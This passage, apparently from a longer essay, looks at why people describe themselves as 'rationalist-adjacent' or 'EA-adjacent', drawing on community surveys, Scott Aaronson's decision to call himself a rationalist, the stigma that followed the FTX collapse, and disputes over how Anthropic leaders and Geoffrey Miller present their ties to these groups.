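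Respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences avoided it (19 per cent for the pair and 23 per cent for the cuts), but those who had been in the community for more than five years did not (22 and 17 per cent). The subgroups had only a few dozen people on each side, and people who finish several thousand pages about clear thinking may already have been careful reasoners. The published analysis grouped respondents by reading, attendance and years of involvement, not by whether they had said yes or "sorta" to LessWrong, so it doesn't show whether adjacent people reason differently from members.

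The 2025 census was due to close on 8 January 2026, with an analysis to follow later that month. No results have been found.

### People the surveys miss

These surveys include only people who chose to take part. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey took 20 to 30 minutes and offered respondents a chance to win one of five free subscriptions (*Take the 2025 ACX Survey*). Someone who reads the occasional post and feels faintly rationalist would be less likely to fill it out than a devoted fan, so the surveys probably undercount people at the outermost edge of the community.

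The LessWrong census has a narrower reach. In 2023, 76 per cent of respondents found the link on LessWrong and most of the others found it on Discord. A postrat who left the site in 2016 and now uses Twitter instead would probably never have seen it. Adding the LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten figures together also counts many people twice, because nearly half of the people who took the 2022 census had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

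Publicity especially affects the counts for small communities. In 2024, 35 people said they were members of the community around *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, a rationalist podcast that had helped promote the census, compared with eight for post-rationality. If a popular postrat account had promoted it too, the order might have been reversed.

The surveys also miss people at the centre of the community. In the early years of the census, its organiser found that some friends very closely associated with the community had not heard of the census until he mentioned it in person.

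The answer "sorta" is also hard to interpret. It describes a degree of membership, which "adjacent" in Brennan's original sense did not. Brennan's friendly guest might answer "sorta" because they go to the parties, or "no" because they don't share the views. Someone who agrees with nearly everything on LessWrong but dislikes joining groups might also choose "sorta", without ever using the word "adjacent".

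People can mean very different things by the same answer. In the 2019 survey, 497 readers said they were enlightened in the literal Buddhist sense, and Alexander asked them in the comments what it was like. One felt that he was the entire universe. Another believed he was probably enlightened but found it mundane. Nobody seems to have asked the thousands of people who said "sorta" a similar question.

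A count of Twitter/X bios that contain "rat-adjacent" or "postrat" would be the most direct evidence, but no such count is known. The closest substitute is the census question about ties to TPOT, which 44 people claimed in 2024.

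## Why people hedge, and what the label signals, 2021 to 2026

In June 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog, in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, that after years of being coy he was ready to join the rationalists. He had just attended LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers at Lighthaven, the community's campus in Berkeley. When he asked Scott Alexander whether there was an initiation ritual, Alexander said Aaronson had gone through it a decade earlier without noticing, then corrected this to two decades.

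People who hedge as he does might do so because they only partly agree, want to avoid stigma, dislike "-ist" identities in general, or want to signal to insiders. One person can have several of these motives, but they predict different behaviour.

### Aaronson's reasons for waiting

Fifteen years earlier, Aaronson already shared the rationalists' outlook and most of their positions. But he couldn't understand why they were obsessed with whether AI would soon become superhumanly powerful, when there were so many other science-fiction scenarios to worry about. He dropped that objection because of progress in AI, and he now spends some of his time on AI alignment. He thinks the rationalists' biggest mistake about AI was underestimating how soon it would arrive.

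Their way of life also put him off. He pictured people in their twenties who lived in group houses, worked at organisations they had started themselves and experimented with sex and psychedelics, while he was a married, middle-aged professor with two children. By 2025 many rationalists had children too, and toddlers were running around the conference. A commenter called hwold objected that the picture had never fitted LessWrong readers around the world who would never visit the Bay Area.

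The community also seemed like a cult, because Yudkowsky wrote in parables and taught that a select few had to steer the future of life on Earth. But at Lighthaven, Aaronson saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else.

Aaronson called his last reason the deepest. He feared that academic colleagues and strangers on the internet would sneer at him, and for years he searched for a description of the community reasonable enough to silence them. Eventually he became more secure in his own position and stopped caring what they thought.

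When Aaronson began calling himself a rationalist, he wrote that all his beliefs were "the same as they were before". He had changed his mind about AI over the years, but nothing seems to have shifted that week. Almost the first thing he did as a declared rationalist was argue with Alexander and others about free will and consciousness. Aaronson suspects that living things differ in an important way from computer programs, which anyone can copy or rewind. He kept this view, though he considered it his biggest conflict with the rationalist consensus.

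### Labels that other people apply

Harald, a commenter on the essay, liked Alexander's writing and would gladly have gone to such a gathering nearby. When a well-meaning friend once called him "Rationalism-adjacent", his reaction was a genuine "who, me?" He found the name "Rationalist" a bit silly, since a few hundred million people outside the movement could fairly claim it. Another commenter, SR, used "rationalist-adjacent" for college friends who liked puzzles about utilitarianism and game theory, though they may never have used the term themselves.

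The LessWrong contributor orthonormal had also given Aaronson the label. Orthonormal's *Rationalists, Post-Rationalists, And Rationalist-Adjacents* (2020) defined a rationalist as someone who tries to build a single probabilistic model of the whole world and use it to make decisions. It described adjacent people as less interested in examining a belief so closely. In a later comment, orthonormal called Aaronson "a prominent rationalist-adjacent" and thought his attempt to avoid taking sides on the interpretation of quantum mechanics fit that description.

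By that definition Aaronson was probably still adjacent in 2025, since he reported no change in how he reasons. But Alexander thought Aaronson had been a member for 20 years. Viliam, another commenter on orthonormal's post, suspected that whether people say they are building on a thinker's ideas or disagreeing with them often depends more on social reasons than on the ideas.

### When the hedge reports real disagreement

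If "adjacent" accurately described partial agreement, the people who use it would disagree with rationalists more than members do. They could also say where they disagree, and would stop using the word when their opinions changed.

In 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias recommended Alexander's writing in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, but said he was neither "a fully on-board rationalist" nor a devotee of Alexander's blog. He found rationalist arguments too abstract. One example was the argument that there are so many chickens that a small improvement in their lives can outweigh almost anything else, depending on how one compares a chicken's welfare with a person's. He had similar doubts about arguments that depend entirely on whether the chance of human extinction is 0.1 or 0.001 per cent.

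A researcher on existential risk from AI, who had once identified as an effective altruist, gave an equally specific account of becoming "EA-adjacent". The researcher had come to reject moral realism, utilitarianism, longtermism (the view that the far future should be a leading moral priority) and the demand to care equally about everyone, and said that none of this had to do with publicity. A critic accepted that people may change their minds but wondered whether the reasons had come after the decision to leave.

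Aaronson fits badly, because he stopped hedging while he still disagreed. His case shows that people can keep hedging after they no longer have a disagreement that would justify it, though it doesn't show that other people's hedges are insincere.

Feminism is a better-studied analogy. Many people begin a sentence with "I'm not a feminist, but" and finish it with a feminist opinion. In 2010 the psychologists Alyssa Zucker and Laina Bay-Cheng called women who hold feminist attitudes but refuse the name "non-labelers", and reported that they differed from self-described feminists in behaviour and ideology. If the same were true of rationalists, people who agreed with the community but refused the name might also do less for it. Glen Kreiner and Blake Ashforth, who study organisations, use "ambivalent identification" to mean identifying both with and against the same group. The term fits Aaronson's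 years of hesitation fairly well. The analogy with feminism is limited, though, because feminism is a mass political movement and the rationalists are a small social scene, and no comparable study of rationalists is known.

### What scandal did to the full label

If people hedge to avoid stigma, hedging should increase after bad publicity and in front of unfriendly audiences. It should also fade once a person has less to lose, as Aaronson's did.

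In February 2021 The New York Times published a long-awaited article by Cade Metz about Slate Star Codex. In Yglesias's summary, the article argued that Silicon Valley was a hotbed of racism and sexism because influential people there read Alexander, who had written things about race and gender that progressives disliked. Yglesias thought this logic was specious, but anyone who admitted to reading the blog could now expect questions about those subjects. Aaronson remembered feeling that the whole community might be about to implode.

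People who had never joined the community felt the discomfort too. Sheon Han had followed rationalist blogs since 2015 but had never gone to a meetup or taken part in LessWrong. In *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay for Asterisk, he wrote that admitting to reading such blogs in liberal or progressive circles can feel like "a social misstep". He attributed this partly to the community's reputation for libertarianism, though only about 20 per cent of respondents to Alexander's 2024 survey were libertarians, while 35 per cent called themselves liberals and 30 per cent social democrats. He thought the bigger problem was that some self-described members took odious ideas seriously.

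Effective altruists had a larger scandal in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was a proud effective altruist and a major funder of the movement. In 2025 a user called Mjreard argued in *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before the collapse began calling themselves "EA-adjacent" after it. Mjreard thought this was a mostly unplanned reaction to the shock, and that it was foolish because most outsiders barely know effective altruism exists.

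Some replies support the idea that people hedge because of stigma. One person who sometimes says "EA adjacent" listed possible motives including status, future jobs and being more persuasive to listeners. They suspected that people tell themselves a more flattering story about their reasons.

But the user conflictaverse had become "EA Adjacent" before FTX collapsed, after Alexander's followers attacked a journalist. Conflictaverse looked into Alexander's politics, disliked what they found and felt that leading effective altruists dismissed the concern. When another user said this account of Alexander was wrong, conflictaverse answered that feeling betrayed by leaders explains why someone leaves, whether or not the feeling is justified. Conflictaverse was also more willing to admit a tie to effective altruism when an outsider mocked it, whereas someone hiding from stigma would be less willing.

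Many people have the impression that use of "EA-adjacent" surged after FTX collapsed, but nobody has counted how many people changed their self-description. Some resisted the label, including the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who wrote in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent".

Effective altruists were also arguing about whether to keep their distance from the rationalists. By 2024 the foundation Good Ventures had stopped funding work connected with the rationality community. Some effective altruists objected to the community's manners or to what they saw as its tolerance of racism and sexism. Others said their movement had learned much of its careful reasoning from rationalists, and feared a conference organiser might now turn down a talk on prediction markets because it sounded too rationalist. Sceptics replied that people could dislike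 a group in Berkeley and still be just as interested in being rational.

In 2025, news coverage of the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, gave "rationalist-adjacent" a darker association. Brennan, who reported in Asterisk that the group had links to six violent deaths, used the term for the Zizians and two other troubled groups. These groups tended to cut themselves off from former friends, which made them nearly the opposite of Brennan's friendly guest of 2015. Brennan traced the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. Used this way, "adjacent" puts distance between the community and people it would rather not claim. Someone with "rat-adjacent" in a Twitter bio means something else, but a stranger who has seen the term only in crime coverage might not know that.

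### People who avoid every "-ist"

Some people would refuse the name even if everyone admired the rationalists. One would expect them to refuse popular labels as readily as unpopular ones, and to have done so before any scandal.

In a 2020 comment on orthonormal's post, Said Achmiz said he disliked calling himself any kind of "-ist", though he thought "rationalist" described him better than it did most people and he would be among the first to defend the Sequences. If pressed, he preferred the older "aspiring rationalist". Effective altruists also tended to avoid their label, on the grounds that effective altruism is a question about how to do good and so makes a poor identity. A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* wrote that many people in Britain who worked on effective altruist causes, including the commenter, would not have called themselves effective altruists before 2020.

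Another commenter said that people who want to seem objective about AI or charity may avoid identifying with a group. Listeners discount a New York Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series, but they give a fairer hearing to someone who merely follows baseball.

Mjreard was unimpressed by the answer "I don't do labels", and pointed out that nobody gives it when asked about their relationship to Nazism. Someone replied that many people who loathe fascism would still hesitate to call themselves "antifascist", because the word suggests activism and membership of groups whose other positions they may not share.

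One newcomer agreed with many of the principles but vowed never to identify publicly as an effective altruist or rationalist, because they expected outsiders to hear "reads a lot of blog posts and probably works in tech or finance". Conflictaverse compared this to being a liberal Episcopalian among people who have met only Mormons. "Christian" would be accurate, but it would give them the wrong idea.

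This explanation doesn't fit Aaronson. In the same essay he called himself a computer scientist, a straight-ticket Democratic voter, a liberal Zionist and a Jew. He doesn't object to labels in general, but he hesitated over one that might make people laugh at him.

### A word for people who already know it

Most people who see "rat-adjacent" in a bio won't know what it means, but LessWrong readers will recognise it. If people use it as a cue to other insiders, they will probably leave it unexplained where insiders will see it and choose other words for everyone else.

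The limited evidence fits this. Like xaneth in 2019, commenters on Aaronson's essay used the short form without explaining it, in "the rat-bubble" and "the rat community". Another reader of the essay was confused even by "Rationalist", because philosophers use the word for something else. Yglesias had the same confusion when he first heard of the rationalists.

But subcultures commonly abbreviate their names, and people often do it out of habit. The comments show that "rat" works as a cue, but they don't show that anyone chose it for that purpose. The short form could also help a person avoid stigma, since friends would recognize the tie and a prospective employer would not. "Rationalist-adjacent" hides the tie less well because outsiders can look it up.

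### Anthropic and "EA-adjacent"

The argument about hedging became most heated over Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In March 2025 Wired quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was closely associated with effective altruism. He had joined Anthropic's technical staff that January to work on safety, but the company did not announce the appointment, according to Fortune (2025). Amanda Askell, an early employee, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was not a theme there.

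Critics found this evasive. They pointed out that Askell and Amodei's brother Dario, the chief executive, had been among the first to sign a pledge to give away a tenth of their income. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company. The critics objected to Amodei playing down ties that anyone could look up, not to her declining the label, and some said they would now trust the company less when more was at stake.

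Among the defenders, an Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist thought the quotations were misleading on their own, and described the company as far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm but far less close than the movement's own organisations. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* argued that Askell wasn't hiding her pledge, since she displays it on her personal website. Another suggested that Anthropic's staff had a substantive reason to keep their distance, because many effective altruists still debate whether anyone should try to build artificial general intelligence, and the company has already decided to try.

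A year later Amodei gave Time a different answer, comparing her position to that of people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but have no political affiliation. The EA Forum user anormative, in *anormative's quick takes*, called this a notable change from the Wired interview. Another user thought only the public relations had changed.

The comparison with politics is fair on the question of membership, since a person can be married to one effective altruist, work with others and share many of their aims without being one. But it doesn't settle the complaint about candour, because someone who declines the name can still acknowledge, in a sentence, facts such as their funding, marriage and previous jobs.

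### Allies on the right

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, spoke about the dangers of AI at the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right. He posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He attacked the hope that superintelligent machines would meet all our material, social and spiritual needs, which he attributed to groups including rationalists, AI developers and venture capitalists. The LessWrong user Kaj Sotala had expected to welcome an attempt to win over conservatives, but thought much of the talk demonised anyone associated with building AI.

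Miller replied that he considered himself a rationalist in many ways and had been active on LessWrong and in effective altruism for years. He said he had described an overlap between the groups, not claimed that they agreed about everything. His critic asked why he had picked that overlap when he could have told the audience that many rationalists, like many conservatives, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The critic guessed that Miller was showing loyalty to new allies, or protecting himself in case they discovered that he was a rationalist. The exchange shows that a speaker can make the same people look like partners or opponents by choosing which overlap to mention.

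In 2026, *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes* reported that President Donald Trump, his AI adviser David Sacks and the Department of War were attacking effective altruism under the motto "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Miller considered this the worst publicity crisis in the movement's history. Others disagreed, and one said that Wikipedia page views suggested much less public interest than after FTX collapsed. Another participant said that the label now "feels like a liability", but still wanted to be altruistic and effective, and was glad to be part of the forum.

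Sacks also described Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety, as a shadowy effort by effective altruists to turn conservatives against the AI industry. Miller, a member who was openly both an effective altruist and a conservative, called this a misrepresentation. His membership shows that the two movements overlap, but not that either controls the other. People who keep such ties quiet make the accusation easier to believe, because anyone who uncovers a tie can present it as a secret.
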